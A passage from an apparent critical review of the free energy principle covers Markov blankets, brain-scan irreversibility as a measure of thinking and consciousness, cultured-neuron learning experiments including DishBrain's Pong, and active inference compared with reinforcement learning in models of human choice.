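The inside and the outside are independent given the blanket's history. Over a short time step, the next external and sensory states depend only on the present external, sensory and active states, and the next active and internal states depend only on the present sensory, active and internal states. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Once the sensory and active histories are fixed, no factor in that product depends on both the external and the internal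 history, so the product splits into an external part and an internal part. The argument requires only that separate noise affects each group of states and that inside and outside start out unrelated. Biehl and colleagues' first system has this independence, despite its correlation of 0.15 at any one moment. A growing child could have it too, because the argument doesn't assume a steady state.

However, without a steady state there are no usual states to return to, so surprisal has to apply to paths. If the noise adds a variance of 2Γ per unit of time, then

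surprisal of a path = sum over steps of (actual change − expected change)² / (4Γ × length of step) + a constant

A system's path of least surprisal is the one it would follow without noise, with every change being the expected one. Saying that a thing tends to follow this path therefore means that it moves as its equation of motion implies, apart from random disturbances.

A child has a least surprising path, but so does a body cooling after death. Friston and Stephan's winged snowflake has one, and so does an ordinary snowflake that melts. The path version also covers organisms that grow, but it loses the link between minimising surprisal and staying alive.

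It also leaves a new gap in the step to belief. The blanket's history separates inside from outside, but an organism at a given moment has only its present internal states. These can support a good estimate of the outside only if they have kept the relevant parts of that history. The theorem does not address how much a bacterium or a rabbit remembers, which depends on its receptors or nerve cells.

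Defenders therefore face a dilemma. Under the weak assumptions of the path version, the principle covers nearly everything, but little follows from it beyond the equation of motion. If they assume a steady state and a blanket at each moment, they can derive the more interesting result that internal changes reduce free energy, at least on average. But those assumptions exclude a growing child and, in general, an animal whose senses and muscles work mainly in one direction.

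The stronger version avoids the objection that a description that fits everything is evidence of nothing. But its conditions fit symmetrical chains better than rabbits, and they fit empty patches of chemicals at least as well as spots. On these results, learning that something meets the conditions exactly would, if anything, lower the probability that it is an animal.

The dilemma does not affect anyone who tests a particular generative model of a rabbit. Friston and colleagues say the derivation is "just a theoretical exercise" until someone writes down such a model.

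## Whether dissipation in the brain tracks thinking

Researchers can look for a link between thermodynamics and thought without assuming a Markov blanket or writing down a generative model. They record brain activity and measure how much the recording differs from the same recording played backwards. The difference tends to grow when people do demanding tasks and to shrink in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and after severe brain injury. This is the most direct evidence linking a thermodynamic quantity to thinking, but the quantity is easy to misinterpret.

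### Counting transitions in a brain scan

*Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues, 2021) analysed scans of 590 healthy adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging programme. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each person was scanned at rest and during seven tasks, which involved emotion, working memory, social judgement, language, matching objects, gambling and movement. Lynn and colleagues divided the cortex into 100 regions and used 176 images from each scan, taken 0.72 seconds apart and covering about two minutes.

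One hundred regions can form far too many patterns to count the transitions among them. The team therefore used a clustering program to sort all the images into groups of similar patterns, such as those with strong activity in visual areas. They used 8 groups, so each scan became a sequence of numbers from 1 to 8. The formula fails if a transition occurs in one direction and never in the other, and 8 was the largest number of groups for which every possible transition occurred at least once in every task.

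The formula is the one that gave 0.83 nats for the molecule that hops among three shapes:

entropy production = sum over all i and j of P(i→j) × log₂ [P(i→j) / P(j→i)]

P(i→j) is the share of all steps that go from group i to group j, and the base-2 logarithm gives the answer in bits. Suppose that in every 1,000 steps a brain goes 60 times from a visual pattern to an attention pattern and 40 times back. Suppose the counts are also 60 and 40 for attention to movement and back, and for movement to visual and back. Each of the three pairs contributes (0.06 − 0.04) × log₂(60/40), or 0.0117 bits, so the total is 0.035 bits per step, or 0.049 bits per second.

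Even a reversible process would get a score above zero in a short recording, just as a few coin tosses rarely give equal numbers of heads and tails. Lynn and colleagues estimated this chance level by sampling images in random order, and checked that the real scores were higher.

### Harder tasks and less reversible scans

The score was slightly above zero at rest and higher in all seven tasks. In the movement task it was 20 times the resting value. Movement accounts for much of the pattern across tasks, since each physical response a task required was associated with a score 0.07 bits higher. The correlation between score and response rate was 0.774, so response rate alone accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation among the eight conditions.

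The working-memory task separates thinking from moving, because people respond equally often in its easy and hard versions. In the easy version they say whether each picture matches a fixed target, and in the hard version whether it matches the one shown two pictures earlier. The score doubled in the hard version, rising by about 0.02 bits per second, which implies scores of roughly 0.02 and 0.04. Even the hard version therefore shows less directional bias than the invented loop of three patterns.

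Lynn and colleagues found that neither head movement nor the overall variability of the signal accounted for the differences among tasks. The increase with memory load remained when they changed the number of groups, and when they compared sequences of up to six images instead of pairs. The evidence from individuals is weaker. A single person's scan was too short to compare the easy and hard versions, so the team used errors as a sign of effort. People who made more errors had higher scores, but the correlation of 0.141 accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation. Errors are also an imperfect sign of effort, because people make them when they stop trying.

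Another method gave the same contrast between task and rest. Deco, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2023), in *The arrow of time of brain signals in cognition*, trained an artificial neural network on scans of 890 people to classify stretches of recording as running forwards or backwards. In 100 other people, it classified the direction more accurately during tasks than at rest. These scans also came from the Human Connectome Project, so the result mainly supports the method rather than adding an independent sample.

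### The scanner's estimate and the brain's heat

A brain gives off more heat, and so produces more entropy, when it thinks harder, but the increase is small. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that measure fuel use with a radioactive form of glucose, which brain cells take up but cannot fully break down. The regions that a task engages take up more glucose, while a network of regions that is more active at rest takes up relatively less. The brain's total use rises by only the 5 per cent or so mentioned earlier. The rest of its fuel use includes activity that continues with or without a task, such as strengthening recent memories.

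The scanner's score rose twentyfold in the movement task and doubled with memory load, while the brain's energy use typically rises by 5%. The absolute values differ even more. A brain that releases 20 watts of heat at 310 kelvin produces about 0.065 joules per kelvin of entropy each second (20/310). One bit of entropy is 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the brain produces about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

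| Quantity | Heat (watts) | Entropy production (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 20 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Extra for a demanding task, at 5 per cent | 1 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Extra for the hard memory task, from the scans | 6 × 10⁻²³, if converted to heat | 0.02 |

At the rate in the last row, the energy from splitting one ATP molecule would last about 22 minutes. Jamadar and colleagues estimate the brain's power at about 17 watts instead of 20, which does not affect the comparison.

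Lynn and colleagues expected the scanner's figure to be far too low. Merging detailed states into groups can hide imbalances but never create them, so it can never raise the estimate. With one group the estimate is zero, and in a steady state it is also zero with two, because every departure from a group needs a matching return. They therefore treat their "information" entropy production only as a lower limit on physical entropy production. But a limit that is about 10²³ times too low gives almost no information about the true value, and a rise in the limit does not imply a rise in the value.

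The method also removes information about how active the brain is. Lynn and colleagues subtracted the average signal across the brain before the analysis, and their clustering program compared the shapes of patterns, not their strength. A uniform 5 per cent rise in activity would leave the score unchanged. The score depends on the order of events, while fuel use depends on their number and size. A guard who patrols three rooms in a fixed order may walk no further than one who chooses rooms at random, but only the first guard's logbook would look different in reverse. For this reason Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues mostly avoid the word "thermodynamics" when they discuss such recordings.

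Someone who thinks irreversibility matters can accept all this. Horiike and Fujishiro (2025), in *Distinct weak antisymmetric interactions shape human brain functions as probability fluxes*, suggest that the brain changes what it does by slightly redirecting its activity, which would explain how it takes on new tasks without using much more energy. They analysed the same 590 people, treated each of seven groups of brain regions as either on or off, and inferred how strongly each group influences the others. The symmetric part of these influences, which is the same in both directions, hardly changed from task to task. The one-way part was only about 14 per cent as strong on average, but it differed between tasks.

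If this is right, the direction of brain activity could be informative about thinking even though fuel use is not. Horiike and Fujishiro did not measure energy use, so their explanation of the 5 per cent figure is a conjecture. Their model also reproduced the observed transitions least well for working memory, the task behind Lynn and colleagues' best evidence about mental effort.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

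*The INSIDEOUT framework provides precise signatures of the balance* (2022) compares states of consciousness using recordings from electrodes on the cortex of monkeys that were awake, in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. The method correlates the signal from one place with the signal from another a moment later, then repeats the calculation with the recording reversed. The two results differed less in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness.

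In *The lack of temporal brain dynamics asymmetry as a signature*, G-Guzmán, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2023) applied the method to fMRI scans of people with severe brain injuries. Minimally conscious patients show small but repeatable signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Unresponsive patients open their eyes but show no such signs.

| Group | Number of people | Average irreversibility | Standard deviation |
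|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 13 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| Minimally conscious | 31 | 0.00076 | 0.00099 |
| Unresponsive | 24 | 0.00039 | 0.00082 |

The averages fall in the expected order, and the differences between groups are unlikely to be due to chance. But the spread within each group is larger than its average, so the score could not reliably diagnose an individual patient. Three unresponsive patients had unusually high scores. They might have had awareness that bedside tests missed, or their scans might have been noisy.

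The groups also differed in ways unrelated to consciousness. All the healthy people and 21 of the patients were in a scanner that took an image every 2.4 seconds, while the other 34 patients were in one that took an image every 2 seconds. The method compares each image with the next, so the time between compared images differed between the two scanners.

The score also depends on how strongly brain regions are correlated, as well as on the direction of influence between them. If the correlation between two regions is 0.4 in the forward recording and 0.2 in the reversed one, G-Guzmán and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0.0045. If an injury halves both correlations, the score falls to 0.00024, about 19 times lower, even though the forward correlation is still twice the reversed one. Severe injuries often weaken communication across the brain, which neuroscientists can already measure with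 ordinary correlations. To show that direction matters in its own right, researchers would have to compare patients whose brain regions are equally strongly correlated.

Psychedelic drugs are a harder case for using irreversibility as a measure of consciousness. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues list them with sleep and anaesthetics among the conditions that lower irreversibility, but people who take psychedelics remain conscious and often report unusually vivid experiences. A low score therefore can't by itself show that consciousness is reduced, although combined with other measurements it might still help to distinguish an anaesthetised person from one who is awake.

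### Why the methods disagree

Several groups have measured irreversibility in the same seven tasks from the Human Connectome Project. Nearly all agree that it is higher in tasks than at rest, but Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues find no consensus on how the tasks rank. Lynn and colleagues ranked movement first and gambling second, while Horiike and Fujishiro inferred one-way influences that were strongest for movement and language. If irreversibility measured the mental demands of a task, the ranking of tasks should not depend so much on the formula used.

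Part of the difficulty is that the 100 regions could form about 10³⁰ patterns even if each could only be on or off, so every method has to simplify. *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy* (Aguilera, Ito and Kolchinsky, 2025) gives a method that works directly from correlations between pairs of units. For 1,000 neurons it needs a million numbers, while a direct estimate would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities. The result is again a lower limit, because it misses any irreversibility the chosen correlations do not capture.

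Lucente, Gradenigo and Salasnich (2025), in *Entropy production and irreversibility in the linearized stochastic Amari neural model*, raise the more basic problem that nobody can calculate entropy production from data alone. They added random noise to a standard model of how activity spreads across the cortex. Whether the model was reversible depended on both its connections and how the noise at different places was correlated. A researcher who assumes the wrong noise could therefore calculate the wrong entropy production for a network.

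The choice of instrument matters too. Lynn and colleagues conclude that the resting brain nearly obeys detailed balance, but they had filtered out all fluctuations faster than about one cycle every 12.5 seconds. In *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles* (2025), van Es, Higgins and colleagues used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. They identified 12 patterns of activity in resting people. For each pattern, they checked which other patterns tended to occur in the first half of the interval between its successive appearances and which in the second half.

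The 12 patterns tended to follow one another in a loop, which takes 300 to 1,000 milliseconds. On a scale where 1 means that every transition goes the same way round and 0 means that neither direction is more common, the strength of the loop was 0.066 in a group of 55 people. The bias is slight, but van Es and colleagues found the loop in five sets of recordings, one of them with 612 people. The resting brain may therefore look almost reversible only in recordings of slow changes in blood oxygen. The strength and speed of the loop were also related to people's age and performance on cognitive tests.

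### Random networks and heartbeats

Irreversibility is not specific to thought. Lynn and colleagues showed this by simulating 100 on-off units that influence one another with randomly chosen strengths. The influence between two units was generally stronger in one direction than the other, but the network had no other structure and no task. Its activity still circulated in loops. When they reduced the random noise, the loops grew stronger and the irreversibility score rose, as it had when people went from resting to working. A rise in irreversibility could therefore come from a change in noise alone.

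Mosam and De Giuli (2026), in *Entangled criticality and irreversibility in random Markov dynamics*, compared real brains with chance more systematically. They generated random tables of transition probabilities with two adjustable properties: how uniform the probabilities are, and how closely each transition matches its reverse. For fairly uniform tables, the entropy production per step is about

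(1 + γ) / 2ε

Here ε measures uniformity, and γ runs from −1, where forward and reverse entries match before scaling, to 1, where they are as opposed as possible. If γ stays at −0.4 and ε falls from 4 to 2, the entropy production doubles from 0.075 to 0.15 nats, although the relation between forward and reverse transitions is unchanged. Mosam and De Giuli conclude that reported increases in irreversibility may reflect more uneven transitions rather than a stronger direction in time.

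Mosam and De Giuli then fitted their model to fMRI scans of 820 resting people. After scaling by 1 + γ, the typical entropy production was about 1, compared with 3.2 for random tables. The comparison is rough because the random tables had 64 states and the fMRI tables had at most 12. Still, scalp-electrode recordings, whose tables had 165 states on average, were also lower than random, at about 1.7. In those recordings, they found no systematic difference in ε or γ between healthy people and people with dementia, although other researchers have reported altered irreversibility in Alzheimer's disease.

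Irreversibility can be measured in systems other than brains. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues cite studies that found it in heartbeats, evolution and social learning. A healthy heartbeat is less reversible than an irregular one, so measures of irreversibility can separate health from illness in an organ that does not think.

A system can also process information without being irreversible. Hopfield's memory network has symmetric connections, so in a steady state it can obey detailed balance even with random noise, and its entropy production is then zero. Neurons A and B cannot hold a memory, yet their sequence is as irreversible as possible. It is therefore risky to infer from a reversible signal that a brain area contributes little to information processing, as *The temporal asymmetry of cortical dynamics as a signature of brain states* (2024) suggests.

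### What irreversibility adds to ordinary measures

Neuroscientists usually describe an fMRI scan by how strongly each region responds and by which regions rise and fall together, which they call functional connectivity. The correlation between regions A and B is the same as that between B and A, so functional connectivity can't show which region tends to lead, but a correlation that includes a time delay can. According to Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues, delayed correlations are also better than functional connectivity at identifying which state a brain is in. This improvement comes from the delay, and delayed correlations can be calculated without the concept of entropy.

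Adding up the imbalances to get a single entropy production also loses useful detail. Horiike and Fujishiro kept the separate flows between states and found that each task had its own pattern. Emotion and language differed from the other tasks, which formed a related group. Two tasks could have the same total but opposite flows, so the pattern of flows is a better guide to what the brain is doing.

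Some of the flows may also originate outside the brain. If an experimenter always shows a cue before a person moves, activity in visual areas will tend to come before activity in movement areas. Even a video of the screen and the person's hand would show an irreversible sequence. To find out how much of the irreversibility comes from thinking, experimenters can keep the sequence of events the same and change only what the person has to do with it. The memory task comes closest to this, and it affects the score much less than the movement task does.

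Lynn and colleagues suggest testing whether irreversibility follows changes in the brain's metabolism. Some scanners can now record blood oxygen and glucose uptake at the same time. Jamadar and colleagues describe a study with such a scanner in which starting an easy task greatly changed the relation between glucose use and functional connectivity, and making the task harder changed it only a little more. In Lynn and colleagues' data, by contrast, a harder task doubled irreversibility. If irreversibility rose with difficulty while glucose use barely changed in the same people, that would be good evidence that the irreversibility of brain activity tracks mental effort and physical dissipation does not.

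## Whether free-energy models have predicted anything new about nervous systems

Irreversibility scores describe brain activity that researchers have already recorded, while free-energy models can also forecast what a nervous system will do next. Several teams have tested such forecasts on cultured neurons or compared the models with rival models of human choices. The importance of each result depends on whether rival theories made it less likely and which part of free-energy theory produced the forecast.

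### Rat neurons that separate two sources

People at a noisy party can follow one voice although their ears receive a mixture of many. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) gave rat neurons a simple version of this problem. They grew cells from the cortex of rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and sent electrical pulses through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources were each on or off at random every second. Each of the first 16 electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 with probability 0.25, and the other 16 had the opposite probabilities. So when only source 1 was on, about 12 electrodes in the first group and 4 in the second delivered a pulse.

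The team repeated the same 256-second sequence 100 times, with rests, over about 14 hours. Neurons at many electrodes came to respond more strongly to one particular source. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many lasting changes in their connections, weakened the effect. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) had already reported this kind of learning and attributed it to a modified Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) then compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The 2023 study went further by forecasting the learning.

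Isomura and colleagues treated all the neurons that preferred one source as a single unit, with an activity x between 0 and 1:

rate of change of x ∝ −ln[x/(1 − x)] + sum of (connection strength × pulse) + threshold term

They then worked backwards to a quantity that falls when x changes in this way, and showed that it has the same form as variational free energy for a model with two hidden sources. In this translation, x is the belief that a source is on, the threshold encodes the source's prior probability, and the connections encode beliefs about which electrodes each source drives. If the connections also change so as to lower this quantity, each one settles at

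strength = average of (x × pulse) / average of x

on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the share of the unit's activity that occurs while that electrode is delivering a pulse. A unit that followed source 1 perfectly would end up with strengths of 0.875 for the first group of electrodes and 0.625 for the second.

The team estimated the thresholds and starting strengths from the first 10 sessions, then simulated the other 90 with the model, using only the sequence of pulses. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted strengths stayed below 4 per cent. The team reports that the model also predicted more than 80 per cent of the neuronal responses in session 100. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), a review, calls this work the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational inference.

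### What the forecast depended on

The error of 4 per cent is the squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, so a typical error could be up to a fifth of a typical strength. If a unit learned perfectly, a forecast of no learning, with every strength staying at 0.5, would be wrong by 24 per cent on the same measure. Real cultures learned less than perfectly, so the error of that forecast would probably be smaller for them.

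The "observed" strengths also come from the model. The team calculated them from the recorded responses instead of measuring synapses, and used the same formula as in the forecast, so some of the agreement comes from the shared formula. The responses themselves are a better test, but even there the forecast was not completely blind, because the team decided which electrodes preferred which source by averaging over all 100 sessions, including the 90 it was predicting.

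The free energy principle contributed most in the step from firing to learning. Physiologists can choose one rule for how neurons fire and a separate rule for how the connections between them change. Isomura and colleagues derived the second rule from the first by assuming that both lower the same quantity. But the firing rule does not fully determine that quantity, because adding a term that depends only on the connections would change the learning rule and leave the firing rule the same. The team assumed that this term is negligible and that the firing threshold depends on the connections in a particular way.

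The resulting learning rule is Hebbian, with a correction that keeps the connections from growing without limit. The same rule written down without any mention of free energy would lead to the same predictions, so the result can't favour one account over the other. Isomura and colleagues reply that cruder Hebbian rules correspond to biased prior beliefs and fail to separate the sources, so the theory is needed to find the right balance. That is a good reason to use the theory as a guide, but showing that it predicts better would require fitting rival learning rules to the same recordings, which the main text does not do.

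The drug experiments test a different part of the translation, the claim that a neuron's threshold encodes a prior belief. Bicuculline, which blocks the receptors for the brain's main inhibitory messenger, raised the average response from 3.0 spikes per pulse to 3.7, and diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, lowered it to 2.3. In the simulation, the team changed the prior probability of a source from 0.5, the correct value, to either 0.8 or 0.2. Both drugs reduced specialisation in the dish, and both altered priors reduced it in the simulation. If a drugged culture had learned better than an untreated one, that would have been evidence against the translation. But many theories would predict that neurons learn poorly when they fire too much or too little, and the modellers chose the values 0.8 and 0.2. A stricter test would be to calculate the prior from each culture's firing instead, and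 then predict how much its learning should suffer.

Isomura and colleagues concede that the free-energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, so translating data into its terms is not enough to validate it. If the forecast had failed, that would have counted against the model of a single layer with two sources rather than the principle itself.

### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connects a layer of cultured mouse or human cortical cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Pulses at eight electrodes signal the ball's position, and activity in two other regions moves the paddle up or down. When the paddle hits the ball, the cells receive ten regular pulses through all the electrodes in a tenth of a second. When it misses, they receive four seconds of unpredictable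 stimulation and the ball restarts in a random direction.

The idea came from active inference. If neurons act to make their input less surprising, they should learn to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable stimulation. The team compared the average rally length in the first 5 minutes of a 20-minute session with the average in the last 15.

| Player | Sessions | Average rally over time |
|---|---|---|
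| Mouse cells (9 cultures) | 101 | Longer, t = 6.15 |
| Human cells (11 cultures) | 138 | Longer, t = 10.44 |
| Cells given no information about the ball | 42 | No reliable improvement |
| Dish without cells | 80 | No reliable improvement |
| Computer-generated noise | 38 | No reliable improvement |

The statistic t measures an average change relative to its uncertainty. If the tests paired the two periods of each session, dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives the size of the effect in standard deviations. The improvement would then be about 0.6 for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, which psychologists would call medium and large. But the sessions came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. The human cells also started out playing worse than a dish without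 cells, so part of their improvement was a recovery from that poor start. By the last 15 minutes, both kinds of cell outperformed every control group. The cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

A second experiment varied the feedback. Cultures improved when misses led to unpredictable stimulation, but they did not improve reliably when misses led to silence and a restart, or when the ball bounced and play continued without feedback. After the first five minutes, cultures given silence still did better than those given no feedback. Kagan and colleagues infer that cultures learn more when the consequences of a miss are less predictable.

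One measurement fits that inference badly. The team used the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a stand-in for average surprise, and correctly predicted that it would fall during play and rise after unpredictable stimulation. However, silence raised the entropy even more than unpredictable stimulation did, and the cultures that received silence learned less. If cultures learn to avoid surprise, and entropy measures surprise, those cultures should have learned more. Kagan and colleagues reply that entropy alone may be too simple an account, since active inference concerns the surprise an agent expects to follow from an action, and they call their results "not conclusive".

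They also mention an explanation that does not depend on surprise. Rapid, regular pulses are known to strengthen connections between neurons, so the feedback after a hit may have reinforced whatever activity came before it, while the irregular stimulation after a miss may have disrupted that activity. The experiment can't rule this out, because the two kinds of feedback differed in rate and duration as well as predictability. Experimenters could deliver the same number of pulses over the same period after hits and misses, regular after one and irregular after the other, and then swap them. If the cultures learn by avoiding surprise, those that receive irregular pulses after hits should learn to miss.

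The experiment gives some support to Leventov's defence of the free energy principle, because the principle suggested an unusual way to train cells that cannot be rewarded with food. But the team did not fit a generative model to the cells, so the prediction came from a general idea about avoiding surprise. Reinforcement by regular pulses could also explain the outcome.

### The dispute over "sentience"

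The title of the Pong study caused more argument than its statistics. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), by 30 scientists, explains what it calls a widespread negative reaction among researchers. The Science Media Centre (2022), a British organisation that gathers expert comment for journalists, had published a milder reaction from an expert who admired the work but found the results unsurprising and described them as simple circuit responses.

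Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. In the free-energy literature, the word means responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, just as "surprise" means surprisal and not a feeling. They agreed that the field needs shared definitions and proposed that papers include glossaries. This definition clarifies their claim but limits what the experiment can show about minds. Friston and colleagues grant a weak form of sentient behaviour even to thermostats, so sentience in this sense does not imply that the cultures feel anything. The interesting claim is that the cultures learned, and the critics' objection to the title does not refute it.

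### Active inference against reinforcement learning

Several studies have compared active inference with reinforcement learning as models of human choices. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to collect apples over 120 trials. A safe path always gave 6 apples, while a risky path gave between 0 and 12, averaging 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random, and participants could give a ranger one apple to reveal it.

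The team fitted three models to each person's choices. Active inference scored better than both model-free reinforcement learning, which learns the value of options by trial and error, and model-based reinforcement learning, which also uses knowledge of how the task works. It did so even though the score penalised each adjustable parameter and active inference had five, compared with two and three for the reinforcement learning models.

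People usually paid the ranger, but this doesn't by itself show the curiosity that expected free energy predicts, because paying is also the best way to get apples. Someone who knows the averages can pay, then take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which yields (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples per trial, against 6 without paying. Better evidence is that, early on, people took the risky path even when they knew the context was bad. The model missed some of their later risky choices, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may have been attempts to refresh a fading memory.

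The listed parameters of the reinforcement-learning models include no term for seeking information. According to *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), reinforcement learning has no built-in mechanism for exploration, so modellers have to add one. Expected free energy already contains a term for seeking information, which defenders of active inference can reasonably count as an advantage. But a fair test of whether people use expected free energy would include a reinforcement-learning model with a bonus for exploring.

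Zhang and colleagues also fitted active inference in a way that dropped its most distinctive prediction. Expected free energy measures reward and information gain in the same unit, so the theory fixes how much reward a given amount of information is worth. The team let this trade-off vary from person to person by giving reward and each of two kinds of information its own adjustable weight. They interpret the weights as features of each participant's prior beliefs, but a reinforcement-learning model with adjustable bonuses could be about as flexible.

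In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) reanalysed four public datasets from the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second set of options. Active inference better described the two datasets in which people planned more and explored in a more directed way. This suggests that active inference can be a good model of some people in some tasks, a limited claim that data can support or refute.

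Other papers address different questions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the learning of DishBrain cultures with that of deep reinforcement-learning programs, but does not test whether the programs explain how the cultures learn. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* makes a theoretical case for building robots on active inference but offers no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

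### Whether preferences can be beliefs

Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, argue that no model built only from expectation and uncertainty can explain decisions, because decisions also depend on utility, or how much people value an outcome. A doctor wants a cancer test that rarely misses a tumour, even if it raises many false alarms. Most samples in routine screening are healthy, so this preference depends on how terrible a missed cancer would be, not on how likely cancer is. People have also fought for political ideals they expected never to see realised.

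Choosing a restaurant puts two of the theory's aims in conflict. If a familiar place serves decent food and a new one is equally likely to be great or terrible, reducing uncertainty favours the new one, while avoiding an unexpectedly bad meal favours the familiar one. Hemmatian and colleagues see no way to decide between these aims without appealing to utility.

The usual reply is that preferences enter the model as prior beliefs. *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020), which applied both kinds of model to human choices, gives the example of an agent's "belief" that it will be fed. The restaurant problem can then be solved by using the diner's prior belief to give each kind of meal a probability. The penalty for a meal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the diner gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information by trying the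 new restaurant.

| Prior belief (great, decent, terrible) | G for the familiar restaurant | G for the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.80 | New |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.20 | Familiar |

So the choice with the lower expected free energy (G) depends entirely on the numbers in the first column. Those numbers are not forecasts of what the diner will eat, and an economist could call their logarithms utilities. The reply therefore shows that the mathematics can accommodate utility, but not that expectation can replace it. Hemmatian and colleagues accept models that take preferences as an input. They dispute Friston's stronger claim, made in 2010, that value is simply the opposite of surprise.

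They also anticipate the reply that people "expect" to be healthy or to get good grades in some deeper sense. A student can think she will probably fail and study anyway, so wanting a result is different from expecting it. They argue that stretching "expect" to cover both makes the theory almost impossible to test.

One proposal adds the expected gain in utility to a penalty for prediction error, each with a weight that depends on the context. Researchers can then measure where each factor matters, but a model whose weights change with the context can fit almost anything unless they fix the weights in advance.

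Active inference and expected utility would differ most clearly over useless information. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that people may respond at random to save effort when payment doesn't depend on their answers. Expected free energy assigns value to information even then, whereas a person who cares only about reward should give up no reward for it. Researchers could fit someone's preferences in one set of tasks, then use the same fit to predict how much reward the person would give up for useless information in another. An accurate prediction would favour the theory's fixed exchange rate between information and reward, and it would count against the theory if people's curiosity bore no relation to that rate.

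### Broad claims and narrow ones

The same difficulty arises in the dark-room problem. If animals act to minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? The standard answer is that an animal's model predicts that the animal will be fed and watered, so the hunger and thirst it would feel in the room would be surprising.

In *The Problems with Prediction*, the philosopher Andrew Sims examines this answer in theories of different scope. Some supporters apply predictive processing only to certain brain functions, others to everything the brain does, and Friston to all adaptive behaviour. A narrow theory can solve the dark-room problem by adding a separate reward-seeking mechanism, but this weakens its claim to be a unifying theory.

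A theory of the whole brain has to explain where the brain's predictions come from. Sims discusses an example from the psychologists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. If people act to avoid surprise, somebody who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket, because wealth would be surprising. Supporters of the theory can answer that a deeper prior belief, about having food and resources, outweighs the expectation of poverty. But this belief can't be learned in the ordinary way, or years of hunger would revise it. Sims concludes that such beliefs must be innate.

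Applying the principle to evolution offers an explanation of these expectations, which natural selection could have built into the body. Sims gives the example of cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night. Their internal clock keeps a rhythm of roughly 24 hours even without outside cues, and one can describe this rhythm as a prior belief. Photosynthesis at an unexpected hour produces phosphate, which resets the clock as a prediction error would. Biologists can measure the rhythm in constant conditions, so this prior is not invented to fit the behaviour. But they can also explain the resetting as chemical feedback. Sims grants that such a broad theory may have no empirical content of its own, but thinks it could still help suggest and constrain more specific hypotheses.

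Friston and Parr (2026) make a similar case for the framework's usefulness in *The phantastic organ*, where they say that the history of predictive coding shows how theory can generate anatomical and physiological hypotheses about the brain. The most convincing tests of such hypotheses would be ones that supporters and critics design together. Neither culture study was designed that way, and Friston is an author of both. Kagan and colleagues point to a collaboration backed by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, but it tests theories of consciousness, not how neurons learn. A joint test of learning could start from the rat cultures. Critics would supply a rival learning rule, both sides would choose their electrodes and fit their models using only the first 10 sessions, and the responses in the other 90 would show which forecast was closer.
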